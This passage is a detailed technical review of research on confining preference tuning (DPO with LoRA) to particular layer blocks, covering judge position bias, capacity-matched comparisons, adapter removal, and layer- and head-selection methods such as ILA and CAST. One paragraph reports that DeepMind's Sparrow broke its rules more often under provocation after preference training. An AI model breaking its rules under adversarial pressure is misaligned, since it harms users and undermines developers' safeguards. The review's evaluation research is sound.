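The −0.12 is the evidence for an alignment tax. DeepSeek-R1 rated the base model more coherent than whole-model DPO in 502 comparisons and less coherent in 378, and the results were similar for the two starting models (−0.13 for Llama and −0.12 for Qwen). Zhang and Dong state that all three block versions "successfully avoid" this tax, but they compared those versions only with whole-model DPO. To support the claim, they also needed to compare each one with the base model. A block version that ties with whole-model DPO on coherence has probably lost about as much coherence as whole-model DPO did.

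The Bradley–Terry model, which DPO also assumes, gives a rough estimate of the missing comparison between each block and the base model. Under this model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. Excluding ties, whole-model DPO had 378 wins and 502 losses against the base model, for odds of 0.753. The global block had 487 wins and 391 losses against whole-model DPO, for odds of 1.246. The product is 0.938, so the global block should win about 48% of its comparisons with the base model. The same calculation gives 45% for the local block and 41% for the intermediate block. By this estimate, all three blocks would lose to the base model more often than they win.

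Such chains can go wrong because language-model judges are not always consistent from one pair to the next. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, these occurred on about 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. They found no cycles among the average win rates of 20 models, but the averages were still not exactly consistent. GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, which had 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have had 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. Its actual win rate was 0.72.

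An error of four points would be enough to put the global block above the base model, so that block may have avoided the tax. The local block would need an error of about five points, and the intermediate block about nine. Zhang and Dong could have settled the question by having the judge compare each block's responses directly with the base model's.

Their claim also fails in a narrower sense, because only the global block clearly beat whole-model DPO on coherence. The local block's +0.03 is unresolved, which means that its 95% interval (−0.028 to +0.088) includes zero. The intermediate block's estimate is below zero. The results for the two starting models also differ considerably:

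| Comparison | Grammar, Llama | Grammar, Qwen | Coherence, Llama | Coherence, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local block against whole-model DPO | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.08 | +0.14 |
| Intermediate block against whole-model DPO | +0.43 | +0.64 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Global block against whole-model DPO | +0.58 | +0.67 | +0.05 | +0.14 |
| Whole-model DPO against base model | +0.60 | +0.63 | −0.13 | −0.12 |

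The local block's pooled +0.03 on coherence averages −0.08 on Llama and +0.14 on Qwen, so it describes neither model well. On Qwen, the local block gained as much on coherence as the global block did. On Llama, it lost to whole-model DPO in 237 comparisons and won in 198, a difference whose interval just includes zero. Zhang and Dong nevertheless take the small average as evidence that tuning the local block does not affect coherence.

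The evidence for the global block also comes mostly from Qwen. On Llama, its leads in coherence (+0.05) and factuality (+0.02) are not statistically significant. Zhang and Dong write that the block's factuality gain is significant "across all models", which is true of the pooled result but not of Llama alone.

Some of their printed intervals also don't follow from the printed counts. For the global block's coherence on Llama, the counts are 236 wins, 209 losses and 54 ties. If w and l are the shares of wins and losses among n comparisons, the standard error of the net win rate is

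√[(w + l − (w − l)²) / n]

This gives 0.042, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to +0.137, which is wider than the printed −0.012 to +0.120. For factuality on Llama, the interval calculated from the counts is −0.023 to +0.071, compared with a printed −0.007 to +0.056. Both corrected intervals still include zero, so both results remain unresolved. All these intervals reflect only the choice of prompts. Each condition had a single trained model, so the intervals don't measure how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

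### The grammar results

The global block had the highest pooled net win rate on all four qualities, and the local block had the lowest on grammar. If the blocks were specialised as predicted, the local block would have done best on grammar and the global block on factuality. Zhang and Dong suggest that better reasoning may lead to more fluent text. That could be true, but the judge may simply have liked the global-block model's responses better overall. Neither explanation supports tuning the first third of the layers for grammar.

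The grammar wins are also suspiciously large. Chaining them the same way as the coherence results implies that each block would beat the base model on grammar in 97% or 98% of comparisons that don't end in a tie. The base models would have to write noticeably worse English than the tuned ones on almost every prompt, which is hard to believe because developers had already trained both base models as assistants. Whole-model DPO would also have to score far below all three blocks and far above the base model, even though it trains every layer that the blocks train.

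Zhang and Dong give an example in which whole-model DPO produces repetitive text and tuning the local block does not. Repetition could explain why whole-model DPO lost to the blocks, but not why it beat the base model by 0.62.

Position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, would explain the pattern more simply. In all four pooled comparisons, the model named first had a net win rate on grammar of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. On Qwen, the four rates were even closer together, between 0.63 and 0.67, although the comparisons involved different pairs of models. If the first-named model's responses always appeared in the same place and the judge favoured that place, the win rates would be similar even if all the models wrote equally well. The October 2025 version does not describe swapping the answer order, a check that the 2026 revision added. Zhang and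 Dong do not discuss position bias, and their published counts cannot confirm or rule it out.

Researchers knew of position bias well before 2025. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of the judges it tested favoured the first answer. DeepSeek-R1 tends to favour the second. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested it on pairs of answers from four preference datasets, with the better answer in each position. On Emerton-DPO, it chose the better answer 60% of the time when it came first and 85% when it came second. On the other three datasets, the gap was between 3 and 11 points. Position bias would therefore favour the first-named model in the October 2025 experiment only if that model's responses appeared second, or if the judging prompt reversed DeepSeek-R1's usual tendency.

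Even the largest of these gaps is too small to explain the grammar results by itself. If the better answer appeared equally often in each position on Emerton-DPO, DeepSeek-R1 would choose the second answer 62.5% of the time and the first 37.5%. The second position would then have a net win rate of 0.25, less than half of the grammar wins. However, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality, and two fluent assistants may well be closer in grammar than the preferred and rejected answers in Emerton-DPO. Allowing ties may have added to the problem, since Xu and colleagues found that it increased a judge's position bias.

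Position bias cannot account for all the results either. On Llama, the grammar wins vary from 0.39 to 0.60, which a constant bias alone would not produce. On coherence, the first-named model lost two of the four pooled comparisons, so the judge was either less biased on that quality or detected real differences that outweighed the bias. If the judge did somewhat favour the first-named model on coherence, whole-model DPO lost more coherence than −0.12 suggests. The blocks' results against whole-model DPO would also be too high, and all three blocks would be further below the base model than the chained estimates indicate.

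A researcher can largely remove this uncertainty by having the judge compare every pair in both orders and combining the two verdicts. If the judge merely prefers whichever response comes second, its verdicts will contradict each other and cancel out. Swapping the order would not remove a preference for a certain style, such as longer or more detailed answers, because each response keeps its style. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparison data alone cannot separate such a preference from answer quality. That matters here because DPO can change a model's style, and a judge may mistake a style it likes for better grammar or logic.

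### The limitations that the authors state

Zhang and Dong acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 may be biased or inconsistent, and that human judges would be more reliable, especially for coherence and factuality. They also call the division into thirds a simplification. Some syntax may persist in the middle layers, and some facts may appear before the global block. They propose finding the boundaries from data instead, by grouping layers with similar activations or by intervening in the model to see which layers a behaviour depends on. Hase and colleagues found that the location of a fact in a model did not predict which layer to edit, and the second approach would face the same problem.

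The paper also cautions that its results, from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and one general preference dataset, may not hold for larger models, other languages, or specialised work such as programming and medicine. The differences between Llama and Qwen suggest that the results may not carry over even between models of similar size. The paper's list of limitations omits the lack of separate objectives for the blocks, the missing comparisons with the base model, and the larger number of trainable parameters in whole-model DPO. Because of this difference in parameters, the global block's advantage on coherence, if real, could come from training fewer parameters rather than from training the last third of the layers.

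## The 2026 test with equal trainable parameters

For the 2026 revision, Chen and colleagues replaced the October 2025 experiment with a narrower test of which layers should receive LoRA parameters when a developer can train only a fixed number of them. They still call the three blocks local, intermediate and global, but the names now refer only to positions in the stack. They no longer assign grammar to the first third or factuality to the last. They completed the judging on July 14 and 15, 2026, so the revision dates from mid-July or later.

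The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with fewer runs on Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 14 billion parameters. Each training run made one pass over 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the dataset used in the October 2025 version, and again added LoRA matrices only to attention. Three other sets of prompts were held out of training: 300 for measuring the loss, 1,000 for generating responses, and 180 for the human study.

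Chen and colleagues also excluded from their main results all adapters trained with an earlier version of their software, after an audit found a mismatch at the boundary between prompt and response. In HH-RLHF's plain-text dialogues, a space separates the prompt from the response. A tokenizer may make that space a separate token when it processes the prompt alone, but join it to the next word when it processes the whole dialogue. The software can then put the start of the response in the wrong place and compute the loss over the wrong tokens. The new version treats the space as the first character of the response.

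### Middle, Selected, All and Matched

The revision compares four ways of allocating adapters, with layers numbered from zero:

| Allocation | Where the adapters go | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Middle third, rank 16 | Layers 10–18, 3.24 million parameters | Layers 11–21, 4.69 million |
| Selected | Block chosen by a search, rank 16 | Layers 10–18, 3.24 million | Layers 9–19, 4.69 million |
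| All | Every layer, rank 16 | 10.09 million | 13.63 million |
| Matched | Every layer, rank 5 or 6 | 3.24 million | 4.69 million |

Matched is the capacity-matched control that the October 2025 version lacked. A LoRA pair's parameter count is proportional to its rank, and the layers of each model have the same shape, so two allocations have the same number of trainable parameters when their ranks have the same sum. In Qwen2.5-7B, Middle uses rank 16 in nine layers, for a total of 9 × 16 = 144. Matched uses rank 5 in 24 layers and rank 6 in the other four, for the same total of 24 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 144.

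If Middle does better than Matched, the number of parameters can't be the reason. Middle differs from All in both the location and the size of the update, so comparing them shows what a developer gives up by training a third of the layers, but not which of the two differences is responsible.

### The window search

Chen and colleagues searched for the Selected block by moving a window of nine layers through Qwen2.5-7B and one of eleven layers through Llama-3.1-8B. They trained every window with three random seeds and averaged the DPO loss on the 300 held-out prompts. An untuned model has a loss of 0.6931.

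| Qwen2.5-7B layers | Loss | Llama-3.1-8B layers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.6919 | 0–10 | 0.6699 |
| 3–11 | 0.6894 | 3–13 | 0.6584 |
| 6–14 | 0.6846 | 6–16 | 0.6559 |
| 9–17 | 0.6799 | 9–19 | 0.6582 |
| 10–18 | 0.6769 | 11–21 | 0.6627 |
| 13–21 | 0.6753 | 14–24 | 0.6725 |
| 16–24 | 0.6811 | 17–27 | 0.6822 |
| 19–27 | 0.6854 | 21–31 | 0.6817 |

Position clearly affects the loss. On Qwen, the best window reduced the loss about 14 times as much as the lowest window, with the same number of parameters. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.0016, far smaller than the gap between the best and worst windows on either model. The last third had the best results in the October 2025 version, but here it ranked sixth of eight on Qwen and seventh on Llama. However, the earlier ranking came from a judge, not from the loss.

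The search first identifies a group of windows that Chen and colleagues call the low-loss basin. This group includes any window whose 95% interval overlaps that of the best window, or whose average loss is within roughly one standard deviation of the best window's. The search then selects the window in the group whose centre is closest to the centre of the middle third, even if another window has a lower loss. On Qwen, it selected layers 10–18 over layers 13–21. Layers 10–18 are the middle third, so Selected and Middle are the same model. On Llama, it selected layers 9–19, two layers below the middle third, with a loss 0.0045 lower than Middle's.

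This rule favours the middle by design, so the positions of the Selected blocks are weak evidence that the middle is best. The losses are better evidence, but their pattern is less tidy than the revision's phrase "intermediate depth" suggests. The best window runs from 46% to 79% of the way up the stack on Qwen and from 19% to 53% on Llama, so the two ranges barely overlap. A developer who copied the best position from one model to the other would miss the second model's good windows.

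Exploratory gradient measurements, which were not in the October 2025 version, may explain why the best windows are where they are. Early in whole-model tuning, the gradients on Qwen were largest in layers 14–17, while those on Llama were large across the early and middle layers and dropped after layer 21. In plain gradient descent, each layer lowers the training loss roughly in proportion to the square of its gradient, so the windows with the largest gradients should learn fastest. The positions of the best windows fit this, although the measurements come from single runs.

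*LARA* (2026), a separate method, gives some support for tuning the middle layers. It keeps the original weights frozen and trains small modules that modify the representation passed between layers. Supervised fine-tuning worked better with modules at several depths, but for preference tuning, one module at a middle layer did as well as six spread through the model. One module has a sixth as many trainable parameters as six of the same rank.

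### Losses at equal size

Middle reached a lower loss than Matched on both models, by 0.0086 on Qwen2.5-7B (95% interval 0.0078 to 0.0095) and by 0.0057 on Llama-3.1-8B (0.0006 to 0.0109). The table compares each allocation's reduction from the untuned loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.6931 with All's reduction.

| Model and allocation | Loss | Reduction | Share of All's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Middle (also Selected) | 0.6769 | 0.0162 | 85% |
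| Qwen2.5-7B, Matched | 0.6856 | 0.0076 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, All | 0.6742 | 0.0190 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Middle | 0.6627 | 0.0305 | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Selected | 0.6582 | 0.0350 | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Matched | 0.6684 | 0.0248 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, All | 0.6546 | 0.0386 | 100% |

For Middle on Qwen, the calculation is

(0.6931 − 0.6769) / (0.6931 − 0.6742) ≈ 0.85

Middle has 3.24 million trainable parameters, 32% of All's 10.09 million, and achieved about 85% of All's loss reduction. Matched also has 32% as many trainable parameters as All, but it achieved less than half of All's reduction.

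On Qwen, the average margin was 0.039 for Middle, 0.017 for Matched and 0.048 for All. Dividing each margin by β (0.1) and exponentiating gives the change in the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. These odds rose by a factor of about 1.5 under Middle, 1.2 under Matched and 1.6 under All, which are modest changes for whole responses. Preference accuracy on the held-out pairs was also only 56% to 60% across the allocations, where guessing would give 50%.

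It is unclear whether Selected or All has the lower loss on either model. Selected's loss was 0.0028 higher than All's on Qwen (interval −0.0010 to +0.0066) and 0.0036 higher on Llama (−0.0024 to +0.0096). Chen and colleagues stress that this does not make the two equivalent. With three seeds, the test could miss even larger differences. The search also used the same 300 prompts as the reported losses, which may make Selected look slightly better than it is.

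For Qwen at 3 billion parameters, All's loss was 0.0072 lower than Middle's, and the interval excludes zero. At 14 billion, the difference of 0.0014 is unresolved. Middle achieved 72% of All's loss reduction at 3 billion parameters, 85% at 7 billion and 96% at 14 billion. The disadvantage of restricted tuning might be smaller in larger models, but three sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend.

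Every allocation used the same learning rate for 625 steps, which weakens the comparison. The losses were still close to 0.6931 at the end, so some allocations could probably have learned more with longer training or a higher learning rate. Middle clearly learned faster than Matched under these settings, but it is unknown whether Matched would have caught up under settings chosen for it.

### Ratings of the responses

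A lower loss means a model assigns better probabilities to responses it did not generate. To find out whether the model's own responses improved, Chen and colleagues had three language models judge answers to the 1,000 separate prompts. Qwen3-Max rated each response from 1 to 5 on 16 qualities, including an overall score. DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-5.5 compared pairs of responses in both orders, and a prompt counted as a tie if the two orders gave different verdicts. This largely removes the position bias that could explain the grammar results of October 2025.

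In the table, a positive number means the first allocation did better. The Qwen3-Max column gives differences in the overall score, and the other columns give net win rates. An asterisk marks a 95% interval that excludes zero.

| Comparison | Qwen3-Max | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GPT-5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Selected against All | −0.020 | −0.043 | −0.029 | −0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Selected against Matched | +0.036 | +0.081* | +0.049 | – |
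| Llama-3.1-8B, Selected against All | – | −0.061* | −0.077* | −0.069 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Middle against Matched | – | −0.076* | −0.083* | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Middle against All | −0.005 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Middle against All | +0.001 | +0.018 | +0.042 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Middle against Matched | +0.094* | – | – | – |

On Qwen2.5-7B, neither the three judges nor the human panel established a difference between Selected and All. Each of the four estimates favours All, though, and the interval for DeepSeek-v4-pro only just includes zero (−0.087 to +0.002). The estimates are not independent, because they evaluate the same two trained models, but they are compatible with a small disadvantage for Selected. On Llama-3.1-8B, both pairwise judges favoured All. DeepSeek-v4-pro chose All's response on 61 more prompts than Selected's, and GPT-5.5 did so on 77 more.

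The results against Matched were mixed. On Qwen2.5-7B, Selected beat Matched under DeepSeek-v4-pro, but the difference was unresolved under the other two judges. At 14 billion parameters, Middle beat Matched by 0.094 points (0.031 to 0.156), and All beat Matched by almost the same amount. On Llama-3.1-8B, concentrating the parameters in Middle lowered the loss, but both judges preferred the responses from Matched.

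Chen and colleagues trained each allocation with three seeds, but the judges evaluated responses from only one, seed 42. The intervals for the ratings therefore reflect the choice of prompts but not the variation between training runs, and a second Middle model for Llama might do better or worse. The judges also did not compare Llama's Selected block, which had the lower loss, with Matched.

AlpacaEval 2 uses a judging model to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. Its result for Llama is different. Middle won 7.6% of its comparisons and Matched won 6.0%, with standard errors of about 0.9 and 0.8 points. The gap is too small to outweigh the pairwise verdicts, but it adds to the doubt about them. Selected won 7.2%, so the search improved Llama's loss but did not visibly improve its AlpacaEval 2 result.

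An earlier case also shows that a lower loss doesn't always lead to better responses. On Qwen3-8B, tuning all layers reduced the loss from 0.6931 to 0.6786, a larger drop than Matched achieved on Qwen2.5-7B. Yet the average overall score from Qwen3-Max fell from 3.306 to 3.264, and the two pairwise judges found no reliable difference. Chen and colleagues ran this case with their earlier software and exclude it from the main results. They argue that a model can't be used to rank allocations when tuning all its layers brings no measurable improvement.

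Instruction following hardly differed between allocations. IFEval contains 541 prompts with 834 instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of words. The revision reports seven comparisons between allocations, each scored in four ways, and 27 of the 28 95% intervals include zero. In the exception, Middle scored 2.76 points higher than Matched at 14 billion parameters, on the lenient score for single instructions. Chance alone could easily produce one such result in 28, since one 95% interval in twenty excludes zero when there is no real difference. Most of the intervals extend about two points to either side, so the test could miss differences smaller than that.

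### The human study

The human panel compared Selected with All on 120 prompts for each of the two main models. Three annotators voted on every prompt without knowing which model had written which response. On Qwen2.5-7B, Selected received 114 votes and All received 146, with 100 ties:

(114 − 146) / 360 = −0.089

On Llama-3.1-8B, the count was 133 to 158, with 69 ties. Both intervals include zero and extend more than 0.1 on either side of their estimates, so a panel of this size could detect only a large difference.

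The annotators were the three authors, all native speakers of Chinese, who read machine translations of the English prompts and responses. Authors might favour their own method, but the votes leaned against it, and hiding the models' identities made favouritism harder. The translations are a more serious limitation. The translation program was told not to correct anything, but a translation can still smooth over clumsy English or introduce mistakes. The votes are therefore weak evidence about grammar or fluency, where the October 2025 version reported its largest gains.

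Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 for Qwen and 0.51 for Llama, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On prompts they saw twice, annotators gave the same answer both times in 83% of cases for Qwen and 89% for Llama.

### Removing trained adapters

The window search shows what a block can learn on its own. Chen and colleagues also tested how much a model tuned at every depth relies on each block. They took the All models from one seed and switched off the adapters in one block at a time, with no further training. They then measured the loss and had Qwen3-Max score new responses on about 300 prompts. A positive change in loss means that switching off the adapters made the loss worse, and asterisks again mark intervals that exclude zero.

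| Adapters removed | Loss, Qwen2.5-7B | Overall score, Qwen2.5-7B | Loss, Llama-3.1-8B | Overall score, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | −0.0006 | −0.100 | +0.0110 | −0.455* |
| Middle third | +0.0124* | 0.000 | +0.0157* | −0.030 |
| Last third | +0.0038* | +0.070 | +0.0021 | +0.017 |
| Layers 9–19 | – | – | +0.0207* | −0.258* |

In both models, the loss depended most on the middle third of the adapters, but response quality did not follow the same pattern. Removing Qwen's middle third undid roughly 70% of the loss reduction but did not change the average response score, with an interval of about 0.1 points on either side. Removing Llama's first third lowered the score by almost half a point, although its effect on the loss was unclear. A developer choosing a block of Llama would therefore pick the middle third based on the loss but the first third based on response quality.

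The revision does not show whether the Llama model with some adapters removed was worse than the untuned one. Tuning every layer had raised Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 5.8% to 7.5%, but the score that fell here was the overall score from Qwen3-Max, and the revision does not report how much the same tuning had changed it. The remaining adapters were also trained together with the removed ones, and using them without the others may itself have lowered the score.

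Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the adapters in one third and switching off the other two. The middle third alone preserved 77% of All's loss reduction on Qwen and 65% on Llama. The first and last thirds preserved 16% and 29% on Qwen, and 50% and 13% on Llama. Layers 9–19 preserved 80% on Llama.

The three shares add up to 121% on Qwen and 127% on Llama, so the blocks partly duplicate one another's effect. Training them separately also suggests this, since Middle alone reached 85% and 79% of All's reduction, more than the same layers preserved when trained with the rest. When the other layers are frozen, the middle layers seem to learn some of what the others would have learned. Hase and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for fact editing, in which many layers could do a job that only some of them do.

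Middle's lead over Matched in the main loss comparison may depend on the choice of prompts. The intervals for that comparison reflect only the three seeds. The intervals for the removal results reflect the choice of the 300 prompts, and on Llama they extend between 0.004 and 0.016 to either side. If the main comparison varies from prompt to prompt by similar amounts, Middle's lead of 0.0057 on Llama might not hold on another 300 prompts. Its lead of 0.0086 on Qwen is somewhat safer because the removal intervals there are narrower.

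### Memory and training time

Middle used less memory and trained faster than Matched or All. On Nvidia H800 processors, peak memory for Qwen2.5-7B was 59.7 GiB with Middle, 77.3 GiB with Matched and 77.4 GiB with All. The memory gap was about the same for Llama-3.1-8B. Each training step on Qwen took 1.32 seconds with Middle, 1.62 with Matched and 1.59 with All.

Middle's smaller number of trainable parameters explains almost none of its memory savings over All. Matched trains exactly as many parameters as Middle but needs nearly as much memory as All. On Qwen, All's peak memory is almost 18 GiB higher than Middle's, but the gradients and optimizer data for its extra parameters take up less than 0.1 GiB.

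The likely reason is the position of the lowest adapter. To train an adapter, the software must carry the gradient back from the output to the adapter's layer and keep intermediate results from the layers it passes through. With Middle on Qwen, this backward pass can stop at layer 10. Matched and All have adapters in layer 0, so it must run through every layer. If this is right, a block in the last third would save even more, and one in the first third would save almost nothing. All these allocations still need a full forward pass, and Chen and colleagues caution that the savings may differ with other software or hardware.

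The window search can easily take more time than it saves. Eight windows with three seeds each make 24 training runs, or about five and a half hours on Qwen at Middle's speed. Middle saves about three minutes per run compared with All, so a developer would need more than 100 later runs to recover the time. The lower memory requirement may matter more if it allows training on a smaller processor.

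Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller search. A developer should first check that tuning every layer improves responses on the intended task, then train the middle third and a few neighbouring windows and compare their losses over several seeds. Given the results on Llama, it is essential to compare the quality of the chosen model's responses with that of both the untuned model and All before deployment.

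### The missing test of interference

The revision does not use the term "alignment tax", and Chen and colleagues no longer claim that tuning one block avoids the tax. The new experiment would not have supported that claim, because the IFEval results and the controlled pairwise judgments compare tuned models only with each other, not with the untuned model.

In the main experiment, comparisons with untuned models showed no loss that a restricted update could have prevented. Tuning all layers raised Qwen3-Max's overall score for the Qwen2.5 models at every size, by 0.17 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.43 at 14 billion. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 31.0% of 817 multiple-choice questions correctly before tuning and between 31.3% and 31.6% after tuning one block or all layers. None of these differences was statistically clear.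 To show that a restricted update prevents harm, researchers need to test an ability that tuning all layers reliably damages. A smaller run on another preference dataset did produce lower overall scores, but it was exploratory.

An overall score can also hide interference, because a model that becomes more helpful but less accurate may receive the same score as before. Qwen3-Max rated factuality, coherence, safety and a dozen other qualities separately, but the revision's tables include only the overall score, so the results neither confirm nor refute the October 2025 claims about particular qualities.

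Every model in the main experiment learned from the same mixture of HH-RLHF pairs, and none learned one behaviour in one block and a second in another. The gradient measurements do not separate behaviours either, because they cover only the preference loss. The middle layers could still be both the best place to learn a preference and the place where learning it does the most damage to something else.

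### Use in deployed models

No developer appears to have reported restricting preference tuning to certain layers in a deployed model. This is weak evidence that nobody does it, because companies publish few details about how they train their best-known systems. Published recipes for open models mostly describe other choices, and some confirm that the whole model was tuned. Mukherjee and colleagues counted changed weights in public models, including Tulu at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Eurus at 7 billion, all of which had gone through training that could update every weight.

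*Olmo 3* (2025) reports the number of preference pairs, the learning rates tried and the value of β for its DPO training, without mentioning a restriction to certain layers. Performance rose with further tuning up to a point that depended on the task, then fell, so the developers varied the learning rate and the number of pairs to find a good stopping point. This limits the size of the update but not which layers it changes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) similarly describes DPO for models of 8 and 70 billion parameters without mentioning selected layers.

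The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a released model whose vision encoder, which converts images into input for the language model, stayed frozen during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. This restricts tuning to part of the system, but not to particular layers of the language model.

The closest precedent is DeepMind's Sparrow, a research assistant described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Sparrow was based on Chinchilla, an 80-layer language model. The team froze the bottom 64 layers and trained only the final 16, both for the assistant and for the reward models that scored its answers. They did this to save memory, since the models could share one copy of the frozen layers, and could run five models at once during reinforcement learning.

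Freezing 64 of Sparrow's 80 layers did not prevent interference. When the team trained the model only to give answers that people preferred, people chose its answers much more often, but it also broke its rules more often when testers tried to provoke it. The team reduced the violations by also rewarding rule-following and adding hostile questions to the training dialogues, with the same layers frozen.

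## Choosing layers by measurement

Cutting a model into thirds fixes the blocks before anyone has measured how the model responds to training. Other methods first measure each layer, or each smaller part of a layer, and use the results to decide what to train. Most estimate how much a part contributes to the new behaviour. This helps a developer skip updates that achieve little, but a part that contributes a lot may also do a lot of damage. A developer who wants to limit interference needs to measure both effects, and the method for attention heads is the only one below that attempts this.

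### A learned mask over LoRA updates

In *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024) ranked a model's LoRA updates by how much the training loss depends on them. Their method, ILA, begins with ordinary LoRA training in every weight matrix. Once the loss has settled, it freezes the LoRA matrices and multiplies each update by an adjustable number between 0 and 1:

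Wᵢ = Wᵢ⁰ + c · σ(sᵢ) · BᵢAᵢ

Wᵢ⁰ is an original weight matrix, BᵢAᵢ is its trained update, c is a fixed scaling constant and σ is the logistic function. Training then adjusts only the scores sᵢ for 128 batches. If an update helps lower the loss, its score rises. The aim is a binary mask, with 1 for updates to keep and 0 for the rest, so the developer ranks the scores, treats the top 75% of the matrices as important, and freezes the others in a new training run. Llama 2-7B has 225 such matrices, so ILA can keep one matrix in a layer and freeze another in the same layer.

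Shi and colleagues ran the search on three datasets, each with between 1,000 and 52,000 written answers for a model to imitate. None contained preference pairs. They report that the important matrices overlapped by nearly 90% between datasets, as measured by the Jaccard index, which is the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was 0.90 or 0.91 on Llama 2-7B and 0.89 to 0.93 on Mistral-7B.

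An index of 0.90 is far above chance, even though two sets that each contain three quarters of the matrices must overlap considerably. Two random sets of that size would share 56% of all the matrices and together cover 94%, giving an index of 0.60. An index of 0.90 implies that about 84% of the frozen matrices are the same for both datasets, compared with 25% by chance. Repeating the search on one dataset with different random seeds gave 0.91 or 0.92, so changing the dataset affected the ranking barely more than changing the seed.

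This stability is convenient for developers, since one search per model may be enough. It is less encouraging for hierarchical alignment, which needs different behaviours to depend on different layers. But all three datasets are used to train models to answer general requests, and a dataset of refusals might produce a different ranking.

The table gives results for Llama 2-7B trained on one of the datasets, No Robots, with different sets of matrices frozen. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. On Vicuna and MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores the model's answers to varied prompts.

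| Frozen matrices | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.58 | 59.46 | 6.23 | 4.70 |
| Lowest ILA scores | 45.78 | 59.65 | 6.30 | 4.93 |
| Random, first draw | 44.23 | 59.71 | 6.08 | 4.60 |
| Random, second draw | 43.98 | 59.11 | 6.10 | 4.68 |
| First in the stack | 44.02 | 59.32 | 6.13 | 4.59 |
| Last in the stack | 44.61 | 59.21 | 6.20 | 4.63 |

Freezing the matrices that ILA ranked lowest improved all four scores, while freezing randomly chosen ones lowered most of them, so training fewer parameters does not by itself explain the gain. However, the random baseline used only two draws, and the improvements are small apart from 1.2 points on MMLU. Across two models and two datasets, LoRA with ILA beat ordinary LoRA in 15 of 16 comparisons. When Shi and colleagues trained the full weights instead, freezing the matrices that ILA ranked low helped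 in 12 of 16.

These comparisons are between tuned models, so they do not show how much knowledge the models lost during tuning. ILA fits the scores to the training loss alone, with no term for knowledge, so any protection of MMLU performance is a by-product of dropping updates that were unnecessary for the new behaviour. ILA keeps an update that is important for the new behaviour even if it harms an old one.

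Training only the top 30% of matrices in Mistral-7B gave an MT-Bench score of 5.37, compared with 5.35 for training all of them, and MMLU scores differed by less than 0.1 points. With the top 10%, the MT-Bench score fell to 5.08. Shi and colleagues don't report results for a random 30%, so other matrices might have done as well.

*GAST* by Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) selects training data as well as layers. For each layer, it picks the training examples that have the most impact there. This is closer to the original idea of teaching different things at different depths, but the method is meant to make tuning more efficient and does not assign particular behaviours to particular layers.

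### Measuring conflict head by head

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own part of the weight matrices. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (ACL 2026), Cai, Wen and colleagues estimated for each head how much safety training would damage the model's general ability, then trained only the heads with the lowest estimates. They call this method Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST).

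The estimate combines two measurements. One compares the gradient of a safety loss with the gradient of a loss on general questions, both taken over the weights of head h:

O(h) = (1 − cos(g_safe, g_util)) / 2

The cosine is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths, so O(h) depends only on their directions. O(h) is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

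For the other measurement, Cai and colleagues switched off one head at a time and recorded how much MMLU accuracy and the refusal rate changed, in either direction. They converted each change to a percentile rank between 0 and 1, called R_gen for accuracy and R_safe for refusals, and calculated

S(h) = exp(R_gen − R_safe)

The conflict score is the product of the two:

C(h) = O(h) · S(h)

Two heads that both have a cosine of −0.2 also share O = 0.6. If one head ranks at 0.9 for general ability and 0.1 for safety, then S = exp(0.8) ≈ 2.23 and C ≈ 1.34. If the other has the opposite ranks, S ≈ 0.45 and C ≈ 0.27. The gradients conflict equally in both heads, but the first head's C is about five times the second's. When most gradients are nearly at right angles, O stays close to 0.5 and the ranking depends mostly on S. Cai and colleagues tested each measurement alone and report that only the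 combined score predicted the damage reliably.

These measurements used 500 MMLU questions and 500 harmful prompts. A single MMLU question changes accuracy by 0.2 points, and switching off one of 1,024 heads probably changes few answers. Percentile ranks can turn such tiny differences into large differences in score.

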